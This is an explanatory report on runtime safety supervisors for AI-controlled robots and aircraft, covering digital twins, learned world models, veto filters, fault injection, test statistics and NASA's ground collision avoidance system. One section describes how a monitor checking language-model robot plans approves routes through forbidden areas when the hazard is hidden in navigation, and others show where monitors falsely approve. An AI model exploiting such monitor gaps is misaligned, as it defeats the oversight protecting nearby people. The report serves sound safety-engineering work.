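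A learned twin, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of the machine and its surroundings. It weakens the premise that real outcomes fall within the predicted range. It often also weakens the premises about how the system perceives its situation and what it classifies as a failure, because the same training data may determine both. Suppose the hospital robot's recordings contain no glass doors. The network may then miss a glass door in the camera image and predict a clear path through it. It also has no example of a collision with glass from which to learn that this is a failure.

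### Programs written by a language model

*CoEnv* pairs an AI proposer with a conventional twin. Two or three colour-and-depth cameras record the workspace, and software reconstructs the objects and their positions in a physics simulator. A coding agent then writes a complete program for all the robot arms. It runs the program in the twin and revises it in response to the errors, for up to ten rounds.

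Every program had passed in the twin, but 15 of 50 real trials failed, spread over five tasks with two or three arms. Ten of the 15 failures came before the task's first milestone, usually the first grasp. In one task, two arms had to lift a ball together, and all four failures happened when the arms first touched it. These were failures to complete the task, not injuries, but they show where a pass in this twin is least reliable. An error of a few millimetres in an object's position can ruin a grasp, though it hardly matters while an arm is moving through free space.

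The deployment software checks for collisions after the simulation. The twin records the arms' joint positions at the end of each basic movement, and the software fills in the path between them. Just before each movement, the software calculates the volume that every arm will sweep through and rejects the movement if any two volumes overlap. This follows the earlier advice to check the final command, but the check compares the arms only with one another, so it would not stop an arm from hitting a person who reached into the workspace.

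No two arms collided in 100 real trajectories, half of them from a version without the coding agent. This puts the collision rate below about 3% per trajectory, with 95% confidence. An assessor would also want to know how many trajectories the check rejected, because the trial is no evidence that the check works if there was nothing to reject. The result also does not support running the system without the human supervision, barriers and emergency stops used in the experiments.

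The arms also replay the approved movements without correcting them from new camera images. The twin is therefore a snapshot during execution, and if someone moves a cup after the reconstruction, the arm still reaches for the cup's old position. *CoEnv* limits its claims to rigid objects in static scenes.

The researchers also used successful programs to train a separate AI model that controls the arms directly from camera images. After training on 200 recorded runs of the real robot, the model succeeded in 10 of 10 trials of one task and 7 of 10 of another. Its movements are not checked in the twin, and training on approved movements does not make them safe. A developer who switches to such a model needs a new check and a new safety case.

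### Plans that hide the route

Language models often propose commands such as "go to the hall" and leave the route to navigation software. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a safety monitor checks only the listed commands. If the hall is permitted but the route to it crosses a forbidden construction area, the monitor does not flag the plan.

The researchers built 12 cases of this kind. The monitor accepted all 12 plans as written and rejected all 12 once the software had expanded each command into its route. It also classified 16 control cases correctly. Because the researchers designed the hazards to be hidden, this result demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how common it is.

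They then took plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, and safety rules from RoboGuard, a monitor for robots controlled by language models. Of the 14 plans, the monitor accepted two that led through the construction area. It gave no safety verdict on another five because of errors in how the planner and the monitor exchanged actions. A supervisor must treat a missing verdict as a veto, which here would have blocked more than a third of the plans. All these tests ran offline on fixed maps.

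The remedy is to expand each command into every route the navigation software might choose, and approve the command only if all the routes are safe. A supervisor that can force the software to take a particular route needs to check only that route. Das and colleagues tested this on 90 combinations of map and route limits, with a hazard on the shortest route, and found a safe detour in 72. Deleting the forbidden area from the map gave the same result every time. The simpler method is therefore enough for fixed no-go zones, but it can't handle a rule that depends on the order of events, such as entering a room only after passing a checkpoint.

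### A proposal for AI-run laboratories

*Safe-SDL* (2026) addresses laboratories in which an AI model plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its starting point is that a model can write a correctly formatted instruction that is physically dangerous, for example by adding two reagents in the wrong order. The framework treats each operation like a database transaction:

1. The AI planner submits a request, and the system logs it.
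2. The system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. The twin simulates the whole operation, including the states it passes through on the way.
4. A trusted software component tests the result against the laboratory's limits.
5. The equipment carries out the operation, and the system aborts it if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.
6. The system confirms that the final state matches the intended one and releases the equipment.

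Reserving the equipment prevents a problem that checking a single action would miss. If two AI planners use the same heater, their requests could each be safe alone but dangerous together.

A separate controller limits the commands during execution, using a control barrier function. Suppose a reactor must stay below 120°C. The controller could allow the temperature to rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit, which is 2°C a minute at 100°C and 0.5°C a minute at 115°C. If the AI's command would heat the reactor faster than that, the controller reduces it only as far as necessary. This works if the cooling is strong enough to enforce the limit, which it may not be once a reaction has started to run away.

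*Safe-SDL* is a design proposal that draws on an analysis of existing laboratory systems and on benchmark results in which current AI models made serious laboratory-safety errors. Those results are a good reason to have a check, but they do not measure how many unsafe operations the proposed check would approve.

Some parts of the design also need more support than the proposal gives them. A laboratory cannot undo the mixing of two chemicals the way a database undoes a failed transaction, so each operation needs its own safe way to stop halfway. A temperature sensor that reads 20°C too low could introduce errors into the twin, the limit test and the barrier function together, although the proposal describes its protective layers as independent. The proposal suggests allowing more autonomy after "typically hundreds" of operations without an incident. Three hundred such operations support only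 the claim that the incident rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, and a rate near 1% is far too high for an operation that could release toxic gas.

### How a world model predicts an outcome

A world model usually begins with an encoder, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the latent state one step later. Feeding each prediction back in, together with the next action, produces a longer forecast. A third network, trained on labelled examples, classifies predicted states as failures or non-failures.

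A twin learned from recordings can cover events that are hard to describe with equations, such as a drink spilling or a stack of blocks toppling. However, it contains no physics beyond the patterns in those recordings. When a proposed action is unlike anything recorded, the network still produces a forecast. That forecast tends to resemble the states in its training data, so if most of those were safe, the forecast will look safe too.

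*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model was used to predict a path into that area, the predicted car jumped out to a safe position in a single step. A conventional simulator might also lack the hazard, but its equations of motion would not let the car jump.

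The mistake is in the predicted transition from one state to the next. Inspecting the predicted image would not reveal it, because a car in a safe position looks normal. The check therefore has to test whether the model's training data includes enough examples of this action in this state.

Errors can also build up gradually. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model's forecast of a robot arm moving an object. The forecast looks normal for the first 30 frames, but then the object drifts and blurs. By the end, the task appears complete, although the real movement would not have completed it. This is a single example chosen for illustration, but a supervisor that looked only at the final frame would have approved the action.

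### Vetoing unfamiliar actions

A latent safety filter uses a world model to protect a machine from any proposer. During training, it calculates a safety value V for each latent state z. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where ℓ(z) is the safety margin in the current state, z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum covers all available actions. A negative value means that the machine will fail whatever it does.

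Suppose the car has a margin of 0.2 and every available action leads into a hazard, where the margin is −0.5. The correct value is −0.5. If the world model wrongly predicts that one action takes the car to a safe place with a value of 0.7, the result is 0.2 and the car appears safe. One such error is enough because the rule uses the value of the best action. This is another case of a search finding the twin's errors. Seo and colleagues point out that a filter can fail in this way even for hazards that appear in its training data.

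During operation, the filter uses the world model to predict the state after one step of the proposed action, then checks that state's value, which already accounts for longer-term consequences. If the value is too low, a learned fallback takes over. The fallback comes from the same world model, so it can also depend on an escape that does not exist.

Seo and colleagues reduce this risk by treating unfamiliarity as a kind of failure. They train several networks to make the same prediction, each from a different random starting point. In familiar situations the networks should agree. In unfamiliar ones, the data do not determine the answer, and the networks often disagree. The method subtracts the randomness that each network expects, since a splash of liquid is hard to predict even after thousands of examples. What remains is an estimate u of how much the model does not know. The new safety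 margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the largest acceptable value of u and κ is a positive scaling factor. In the car example, let ε and κ both be 1 and let u be 3 for the imaginary jump. The margin after the jump becomes 1 − 3 = −2, the escape no longer looks safe, and the filter vetoes any action that leads to this position.

The researchers set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recordings held out of training. With a 5% setting, the method aims to recognise at least 95% of familiar transitions as familiar, which limits needless vetoes. The calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, so the method does not guarantee how many of those it will catch and does not limit false approvals.

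The researchers tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm by remote control in a game of Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall are missing from the training data. They report that the filter detected possible failures early and guided the arm back to familiar conditions. A safety case would need the rate at which the filter misses hazards deliberately left out of the training data, which fault-injection testing can measure.

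### Scoring an action without simulating it

Some learned supervisors predict directly whether an action is acceptable, without forecasting its effects. This means they can't produce a false forecast, but the divergence alarms described earlier won't work with them. Those alarms compare a predicted movement with the real one, and these supervisors output only a single score.

| System | What it does with a proposed action | Where it was tested |
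|---|---|---|
| *CoEnv* | Simulates the whole program in a physics-based twin | Real robot arms |
| *Safe-SDL* | Would simulate the whole operation in a twin | Design proposal |
| Latent safety filter (Seo and colleagues) | Predicts one step with a world model, then applies a learned safety value | Simulation and a real robot arm |
| Pre-VLA (Sun and colleagues) | Scores it directly | Simulation |
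| TAIL-Safe (Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*) | Scores it directly; the twin supplies training data and current images | Simulation and a real robot arm |

Pre-VLA checks the output of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It examines five steps of movement at a time and predicts whether they are valid. If it predicts they are invalid, the proposer tries again, up to five times. The same check can also screen actions before they enter a world model, as in the drifting forecast described above.

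On a test set of about 100,000 actions, Pre-VLA accepted 2% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. These rates do not directly measure safety, because the labels came from another learned model that estimated how much each action would help to complete the task, with penalties for collisions and later failures. An action could therefore be labelled invalid because it was useless, even if it was safe. The paper describes the test set as 20% invalid, but its accuracy and precision figures imply about 11%.

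Sun and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each of four groups of tasks. Pre-VLA raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals did not consistently improve the rate, so the gain came from the check, not the extra proposals. But in a separate sample of 60 failed runs, Pre-VLA had classified about half of the actions as valid.

Each check took 184 milliseconds on average, and the complete decision took about 1.1 seconds, up from 0.6. That may be fast enough for a slow arm at a table, but the hospital robot would travel 1.65 metres in that time. Pre-VLA also has two design choices that would be unacceptable in a safety function: it lets the first 20 steps of each task through unchecked, and if all the candidates fail, it carries out the one with the best predicted score, as the e-puck engine did.

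### TAIL-Safe and its limits

TAIL-Safe protects a robot arm that has learned a task by imitating people. Ahmed and Begum photograph the workspace for five minutes and reconstruct it with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. They run the arm's controller in this twin about 500 times per task, moving and rotating the objects and adding noise to the commands. About 40% of the runs fail, providing examples of failure without risk to the real robot.

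At each step, three measurements describe whether the target object is visible, recognisable and graspable. A small network combines them, giving more weight to visibility on the approach and to graspability near contact. Training works backwards from the end of each run, so that an action receives a low score if anything after it went wrong. In operation, the monitor approves actions with a score of zero or more. If the score is negative, it makes up to ten small adjustments to the command to raise the score.

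With the monitor on, the real arm succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks. Without it, the reported success rates were 25% and 20%. The paper's figures need clarification, because 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

The results apply only while objects stay within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations and the lighting leaves them visible. According to the paper, the scores become unreliable beyond those limits. Ahmed and Begum are more optimistic on their project page, where they report that the monitor caught every extreme situation they tried. A safety case should use the paper's limits and add a separate check that the objects are within them, since the score cannot reliably show whether it is valid.

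It is also unclear how much warning the monitor gives. The project page and the paper's appendix report an average of about 23 milliseconds before failure, but the main text reports 410. The arm receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so a 23-millisecond warning may leave no time for even one corrected command. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel about 1 cm in 23 milliseconds and 20 cm in 410. The calculation takes 2.8 milliseconds, but it uses visual measurements that the system refreshes ten times a second, so those measurements can be about 100 milliseconds old.

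On test data, the monitor judged 0.84% of unsafe states to be safe. The twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. This second figure measures the twin's errors rather than the score's, but the twin supplied the score's training data, so the score cannot account for failures that never occur in the twin. Ahmed and Begum accept that it may be slightly optimistic near contact, the same weak point as in *CoEnv*.

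TAIL-Safe also defines safety as completing the task. None of its three measurements concerns a person, so a hand next to the target object would affect them only if it blocked the camera's view or made the object harder to recognise or grasp. TAIL-Safe therefore monitors reliability, and a machine that works near people needs a separate safeguard to protect them.

Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement as a warning of failure. They trained five copies of the arm's controller and measured how much their proposed actions differed. Given one safe and one unsafe state, this measure ranked the unsafe one as riskier only 52.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The copies tended to make the same mistake. This result does not refute the latent safety filter, because the copies were proposers rather than world models and they failed in familiar conditions. But it is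 a reason to test whether networks trained on the same data disagree when they are wrong.

### Silent failures

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on deciding whether to carry out an AI model's proposed action. It defines a silent failure as an approval that is wrong in the true situation or based on insufficient evidence, while the system keeps running as if nothing had happened. This is broader than a false approval because it includes poorly supported approvals of actions that turned out to be harmless by luck. Counting those is sensible, since approving an action on the same weak evidence may lead to an injury next time.

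His example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 0.2-metre margin. A hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can rely on, but its map is out of date and shows more. A check on the language of the instruction passes "move to the target pallet" because the request is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it uses the outdated map. No component reports a fault, and the robot drives on.

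In his survey of 11 lines of research, Or concludes that none supplies a complete check. By this he means a check that covers the purpose of the action, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, local rules, timing, the fallback and the records needed for an investigation. He is the founder and chief executive of the company STATE16, and the ratings in the survey are his own interpretation, so the claim deserves an independent test.

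*CoEnv* does not follow changes in the scene during a movement, Pre-VLA has no safe fallback, and TAIL-Safe does not account for people. RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' tests, according to Or, but Das and colleagues found that a monitor using RoboGuard's rules accepted plans with a hazard hidden in the route.

The claim is weaker when applied to designs. *Safe-SDL* includes some provision for nearly everything on Or's list, from recording sensor readings to keeping signed logs, although it has not yet shown that the parts work together. The way Or divides the field also makes his conclusion almost inevitable. Research on estimating uncertainty, for example, was never meant to provide a fallback. Runtime assurance is the closest to a complete approach, and he rates it as assuming a valid state estimate, but an engineer could add a sensor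 check to its monitor.

The most important number in a safety case for a learned twin is the false approval rate, which is how often the world model predicts a safe outcome for an action that is unsafe in reality. The results that Or collects do not measure this rate, and Or notes that results of this kind mix task success, prediction quality and speed. WoVR raised its success rate on real robots from 61.7% to 91.7% by controlling errors in its imagined futures, which suggests that such errors are common enough to matter. EvoVLA reduced a measure of hallucination from 38.5% to 14.8%.

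He proposes a more useful measure, the share of unsafe actions that the supervisor stops before the machine is committed to them. If a supervisor vetoes 98 of 100 unsafe actions but 30 of the vetoes come too late, it has stopped only 68. Until a developer has measured this for a learned twin on the real machine, the twin should help choose actions, but the safety claim should not depend on it. The hospital robot could use a world model to prefer routes that people are unlikely to cross, while the braking calculation and a separate laser scanner determine whether it may move.

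## Testing the supervisor

Ordinary operation takes too long to reveal how often a supervisor falsely approves an action. The hospital robot makes about one unsafe proposal in 1,000 hours, so observing 200 of them would require running one robot continuously for 23 years. Testers therefore have to create unsafe proposals on purpose, and they need a trustworthy way to find out what would have happened if the robot had carried out each one.

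### Why a twin cannot test itself

The easiest test bench uses the supervisor's own twin to simulate the real world, which made the e-puck engine look much safer than it was. Such a bench can expose a coding mistake or a horizon that is too short, but not an error in the twin, because the same model produces both the prediction and the outcome. If the twin lacks a glass door, the simulated robot drives through without a collision and the bench records the supervisor's approval as correct.

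The outcome has to come from an independent reference, which can be the machine itself, a recording of it or a separate simulator. A simulator is a good enough reference only if it meets these conditions:

- It shares no physics code, parameter values or maps with the twin.
- It includes effects that the twin leaves out, such as wheel slip and reflections from glass.
- It gives the supervisor raw sensor data with noise and blind spots, not the true positions of objects.
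- The developer has compared it with the real machine across the validity domain.
- Nobody has adjusted the twin to match it.

Testers can check the bench itself by introducing an error. For example, they can halve the floor's friction or add a glass door in the reference, while leaving the twin unchanged. If the bench still records no false approvals in situations where that error matters, it cannot detect the errors it was built to find.

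### A plan in six stages

The stages run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that simple mistakes come to light before anyone books a test hall.

| Stage | What decides whether a verdict was right | What it finds best | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the decision code | A written specification | Coding mistakes | Whether the twin is accurate |
| Inject faults | An independent simulator | Weak responses to known faults | Faults that nobody listed |
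| Run a large simulated campaign | An independent simulator | Rare combinations of conditions | Errors in the reference |
| Replay recorded operation | What happened on the day | Needless vetoes | What would have followed a veto |
| Run in shadow mode | The machine at work | Late verdicts and unfamiliar conditions | The effect of enforcing vetoes |
| Test on hardware | The machine in staged danger | Errors in braking, sensing and timing | Very low failure rates |

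The decision code compares the simulated clearance with the margin, chooses between the new plan and the stored one, and sends a command to the motors. It is short enough for engineers to prove it correct or to test every branch. Missing values need particular attention because many programming languages return "not a number" when a calculation fails, and checking whether this value is above or below a limit always gives "false". A rule that vetoes a movement if its clearance is below 0.4 metres will therefore approve a movement whose clearance is unknown, while a rule that approves a movement only if its clearance is at least 0.4 metres will veto it.

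Testers can also measure how thorough their tests are by planting small errors in the code, such as a reversed sign, and counting how many the tests catch. Vanderelst and Winfield's one-line change, which turned a helpful robot into a harmful one, is a good example of an error to plant.

### Injecting faults systematically

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and recording how the system responds. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to do this for AI-controlled robot arms in simulation. It uses eight types of fault drawn from the safety literature, which enter through the robot's observations, instructions, surroundings, actions or their timing. One fault swaps the roles of two objects in the instruction. Another makes an arm let go of an object before the receiver is ready, and a third holds back one arm's commands.

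For every test, the software records whether the planned fault occurred, whether the robot broke a safety rule and whether it finished the task. Checking that the fault occurred prevents the common mistake of counting a pass when the robot never faced the fault. For example, hiding people from the camera doesn't test the robot if nobody is in view.

Tian and colleagues tested two AI controllers on six tasks with eight possible faults. Of the 96 combinations, 74 were applicable. The researchers attempted all 74 five times each but obtained valid evidence for only 63. A safety case should count the other 11 as untested, not as passed. In 82 runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule, so a test that recorded only task success would have counted those runs as passes.

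The method exposed the robots to safety challenges about as often as picking valid faults at random did, so its advantage is coverage and a traceable record rather than more dangerous situations per test. The study tested the controllers without a supervisor and used no real robots. To adapt the method to a self-supervising machine, testers should inject physical faults into the reference and leave the twin unchanged.

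| Where the fault enters | Fault for the hospital robot | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Remove a person from the camera data for one second | Stop before contact, using the laser scanner |
| Instructions | Send the robot to a ward it may not enter | Veto the route |
| Surroundings | Halve the floor's friction | Stop within the safety margin |
| Actions | Weaken the brakes by 40% | Stop, raise a divergence alarm and reduce speed |
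| Timing | Delay verdicts by 0.3 seconds | Carry out the stored braking plan |

### Looking for hazards in a twin

Simulating people and machines together can reveal dangerous situations that nobody thought to include in a list of faults. Researchers at Sheffield, York and Bremen used this approach in a project on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. *A Modular Digital Twinning Framework for Safety Assurance of Collaborative Robotics* (Douthwaite, Lesage and colleagues, 2021) describes a twin of a spot-welding cell, built in a video-game engine when Covid restrictions limited access to the laboratory. The twin includes a human operator, a robot arm, a safety scanner and a light barrier.

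The twin is connected to an automatically generated safety controller and a separate module that evaluates the controller. Engineers write each safety claim as a condition that the software can test, for instance that the arm never moves at full speed while someone is inside the light barrier. A simulated operator can then reach across the bench at the most dangerous moment, a test that would be unsafe with a real person.

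Testers can track their progress by counting the situations the simulation has covered. With five operator positions, four robot activities and three sensor states, there are 60 combinations, and any that the simulation never reached are gaps in the test. These tests give good evidence about the controller's logic but weaker evidence about distances and forces, because the game engine provides only basic physics. The framework also saves work by letting engineers develop a safety tool in the twin and deploy it through the same environment. However, if the supervisor later uses this twin for its predictions, it needs to be tested against a different reference.

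### How many tests are enough

If a supervisor approves none of the unsafe proposals in n independent tests, its false approval rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A supervisor that falsely approves a fraction p of unsafe proposals has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of approving none of them in n tests. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

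The bound rises if the tests produce failures. The table shows how many tests the hospital robot would then need to support its assumed false approval rate of 1.5%.

| False approvals in the test | 95% upper bound | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 200 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 316 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 420 |

A short test that allows no failures will reject many good supervisors. A supervisor whose true rate of false approvals is 0.5%, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of making none in 200 tests. It has a 65% chance of making no more than two in 420 tests. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing starts. A developer who keeps adding tests until the results are good enough has more than a 5% chance of passing a supervisor that should fail.

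The formula also assumes that each test gives new information. Suppose testers run 100 trials at each of ten places and see no false approvals. If the result depends only on the place, for example on whether it has a glass door, the 1,000 trials count as only ten tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 26%.

### Why most vetoes are needless

A supervisor can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it intervenes, if unsafe actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe, and the supervisor vetoes 98.5% of unsafe actions and 1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it would veto about 99 of the 100 unsafe actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so about 99% of its vetoes would be wrong.

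| | Vetoed | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 98.5 | 1.5 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 98.5 of about 10,100 vetoes are correct, or roughly one in 100. For half of the vetoes to be correct, the supervisor would have to cut its needless veto rate from 1% to about 0.01%. The hospital robot has an even higher ratio of needless to correct vetoes. It stops needlessly once every two hours and correctly vetoes an unsafe proposal about once every 1,000 hours, or around 500 needless stops for each correct veto.

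This is a practical problem because staff who have seen hundreds of pointless stops will expect the next one to be pointless too, and may ask for a looser criterion. The problem is not visible in overall accuracy. The supervisor in the table gives the right verdict 99% of the time, but a supervisor that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time. A test report should therefore give the false approval rate and the needless veto rate separately, and state how often unsafe actions occur.

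### Replay, shadow mode and hardware

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the supervisor and compare its decisions with what happened. Replay takes few resources and shows within hours whether a new version would have stopped the robot more often than the old one. If a recorded movement ended safely, vetoing it was probably unnecessary, although someone should review the near misses. But the recording doesn't change when the supervisor vetoes a movement. After the first veto, the real robot would have been somewhere else, and the people around it would have behaved differently.

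Shadow mode uses live data instead. The supervisor runs on the machine and logs its verdicts, while another form of protection, such as a human driver or a laser scanner, keeps people safe. This tests the supervisor's speed under a real computing load. At one needless stop every two hours, 100 hours would produce about 50 examples, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The same period would contain an average of only 0.1 unsafe proposals, so shadow mode is good for measuring needless vetoes but very slow for measuring false approvals. It also leaves retries untested, because the proposer never receives a veto.

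Hardware tests put the real machine into staged danger, sometimes with a virtual obstacle. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, used a real Learjet and terrain from a digital database to test software that steers an aircraft away from the ground. Based on the tests, he recommended that the software keep checking the terrain during the escape and control the climb angle more precisely. The hospital robot could similarly brake in an empty hall for a trolley that testers have added to its sensor data. This tests the brakes, the timing and the twin's motion model, but not whether the robot can detect a real trolley, so other tests need physical obstacles and soft dummies.

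### How automatic ground collision avoidance works

Systems like the one in the Learjet have been through more of these stages than most supervisors, and one version has been in service since 2014. They are meant to stop a working aircraft from flying into the ground when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed evaluation of a version for light aircraft, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The software is part of NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which is based on the agency's earlier technology for military aircraft. The researchers used a version tuned for the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane.

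The software repeats the following check once a second:

1. It loads the stored heights of the surrounding terrain.
2. A predictor takes the aircraft's current speed, bank angle and other measurements, and calculates about 20 seconds of three possible escapes, namely a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn.
3. The software compares each path with the terrain. An escape remains available as long as its whole path clears the ground by at least 50 feet (15 metres).
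4. While any escape is available, the pilot keeps control. When the last one comes within 50 feet of the terrain, the system takes over and flies it.
5. The pilot gets control back once the danger has passed.

Suppose the aircraft is flying up a narrowing valley. The straight climb may become unavailable first, then the left turn. The system does nothing, because the pilot can still escape to the right. It acts only when the right turn is about to become unavailable too.

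This closely resembles a check in a digital twin. The predictor is a model of a particular type of aircraft, it starts from live measurements, and its forecast determines whether the pilot or the software is in control. Leaving the pilot in control for another second amounts to an approval, and taking over amounts to a veto. The main difference is that the software simulates only the fallbacks, not what the pilot is about to do, and allows anything as long as one fallback remains. Because mountains don't move, the task is also easier than the hospital robot's.

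*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by the FAA VAIL Project, ranks the system's requirements in an order that is unusual for a safety device: do no harm, then don't interfere with normal flight, then avoid the ground. If the system cannot verify its orientation sensors, it switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash. A hospital robot should instead stop when in doubt, because stopping is usually safe. The safety case has to account for the time the system is switched off. A system that prevents 98.5% of crashes when it is on, but is on for only 95% of dangerous moments, prevents about 94% of crashes overall.

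### Comparing predicted and simulated paths

Hook and colleagues first tested the predictor alone. They ran it alongside JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with a much more detailed model of the aircraft. JSBSim represents the pilot, the fuel in each wing and the luggage as separate masses, while the predictor uses only the total weight. Both started from the same speed, position and attitude. An autopilot flew each escape in JSBSim so that the researchers could compare the simulated path with the predicted one.

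The predictor surrounds each path with a zone of sideways uncertainty that widens with distance. The software checks only the terrain inside this zone. An aircraft that leaves the zone may hit a hillside the software never checked, so the researchers counted any exit from the zone as a predictor failure. They ran 645 trials, changing one condition at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Condition varied | Straight climb | Left turn | Right turn |
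|---|---|---|---|
| 14 speeds from 55 to 120 knots | Always inside the zone | Outside at 10 speeds | Outside at 5 speeds |
| 8 normal loads | Always inside | Outside with 4 loads | Always inside |
| 84 combinations of wind speed and direction | Always inside | Outside in winds above 10 knots | Outside in winds above 10 knots |

The largest departures in the speed and wind tests were about 200 feet, both in left turns. Starting from a bank of up to 35 degrees caused little trouble, but when the aircraft started from 60 degrees, it strayed as much as 600 feet outside the zone. In the weight tests, errors grew with the total load and depended much less on how far forward or back the load was placed.

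Hook and colleagues describe the predictor's overall performance as exceptional, which is fair for the straight climb but overstates how well it forecast the turns. In their later simulations of the whole system, only 598 of 49,804 takeovers (1.2%) used the straight climb, so the system nearly always relied on the turns, which the predictor forecast less well.

### More than 60,000 simulated flights

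To test the whole system, the researchers had an autopilot deliberately fly a simulated Cessna towards the ground from random positions above southern California, half of it fairly flat and half mountainous. They also varied the speed, bank angle, rate of descent and wind. They excluded any flight in which the system would have had to take over at the start. Of 64,493 flights, 49,804 led to a takeover, and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those. The system therefore prevented a crash in 98.45% of the flights it took over. The aircraft crashed without a takeover in one other flight, which the researchers discarded because it had begun too close to the ground.

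Each of the 771 crashes counts as a false approval because the system left the pilot in control until no escape worked. Many happened near the aircraft's stalling speed or in steep mountains. A slow aircraft has little energy to exchange for height, and the recovery autopilot first holds it level until it reaches 75 knots, the aircraft's best climbing speed. High ground makes this worse because the engine produces less power in thin air. Left turns failed in 3.4% of takeovers and right turns in 1.2%, reflecting the predictor's weakness in left turns.

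The checking rate may have contributed too, although the researchers did not test this. At 90 knots the aircraft covers about 150 feet in the second between checks. If it is descending at 1,000 feet a minute towards ground that rises one foot in every five, it loses about 47 feet of clearance in that time, almost the whole 50-foot buffer.

With so many flights, chance alone could move the 98.45% by only about 0.1 percentage points either way. Three other sources of doubt are much larger. One is that the researchers chose the range of conditions, so the figure is an average over their flights, not over the accidents that real pilots have. For example, right turns made up 84% of takeovers, and the evaluation does not explain why. If left and right turns had been equally common and had kept their failure rates, about 2.3% of takeovers would have ended in a crash, instead of 1.55%.

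In the large campaign, the simulated aircraft also always weighed 1,754 pounds, with one pilot and little fuel. Earlier trials had shown that the predictor performs poorly with heavy loads, so an aircraft carrying a family of four and their luggage could have considerably less protection.

The most serious doubt is whether the reference was independent enough of the predictor. The researchers adjusted the predictor until it matched the Cessna and recovery autopilot in JSBSim, then used that same simulated aircraft to represent reality. The predictor and JSBSim are separate programs, so a coding mistake in one would probably not appear in the other. But if the simulated Cessna climbs better than a real one, the predictor has the same error and the test will not reveal it. The terrain check was more independent, because the researchers judged crashes against a detailed government map while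 the system used NASA's compressed one. In most cases the compressed map placed the ground about 15 feet too high, which is an error on the safe side. A similarly independent check of the climb would need a real aircraft.

### Takeovers on ordinary flights

To measure needless takeovers, Hook and colleagues replayed the position signals that Cessna 172s had broadcast around Van Nuys airport, near Los Angeles, from January to April 2021. The data covered 8,241 flights and 3,377 hours. None of the flights ended in a collision, but the system would have taken over in 34% of them, 6,757 times in all, or twice per flight hour. If a real ground collision threatened once in 100,000 hours (an illustrative figure), there would be about 200,000 needless takeovers for each necessary one.

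Most of the takeovers happened near runways, because a normal landing looks like a flight into the ground. A takeover there could itself cause an accident by making the aircraft climb or turn unexpectedly close to the ground. The software ignores warnings inside a rectangle around each runway on its list. In the data for March, these rectangles cut the number of takeovers from 3,482 to 1,819, but they were too small for pilots practising repeated landings, who often triggered the system just before they reached the runway. Position errors sometimes placed an aircraft outside the rectangle when it was actually above the runway. Landing sites not on the list had no rectangle.

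Hook and colleagues suggest ignoring warnings within a set distance of any airstrip. This would prevent many needless takeovers but would also remove protection from a pilot about to hit a hill near the airport.

The predictor's caution is another likely cause of needless takeovers. In the simulated flights, most takeovers left more than the required 50 feet of clearance because the aircraft usually climbed better than predicted, so the system was acting earlier than it needed to. Less pessimistic predictions would reduce needless takeovers but could increase crashes, so any change in the settings means repeating both tests.

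The replay has errors. The broadcasts give position and speed about once a second but not the bank angle, which the researchers had to estimate from the curve of the path, without wind data. In a few cases, a false altitude reading made the aircraft appear to drop almost to sea level within seconds. The 34% also includes several takeovers during practice emergency landings that the researchers judged to be justified. A developer can avoid most of these problems by recording the supervisor's inputs from the first day of operation.

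### The F-16 record

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, writes that the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA jointly developed the military version, and that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The F-16 version needs only one escape maneuver, rolling level and pulling up, because a fighter climbs so strongly. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

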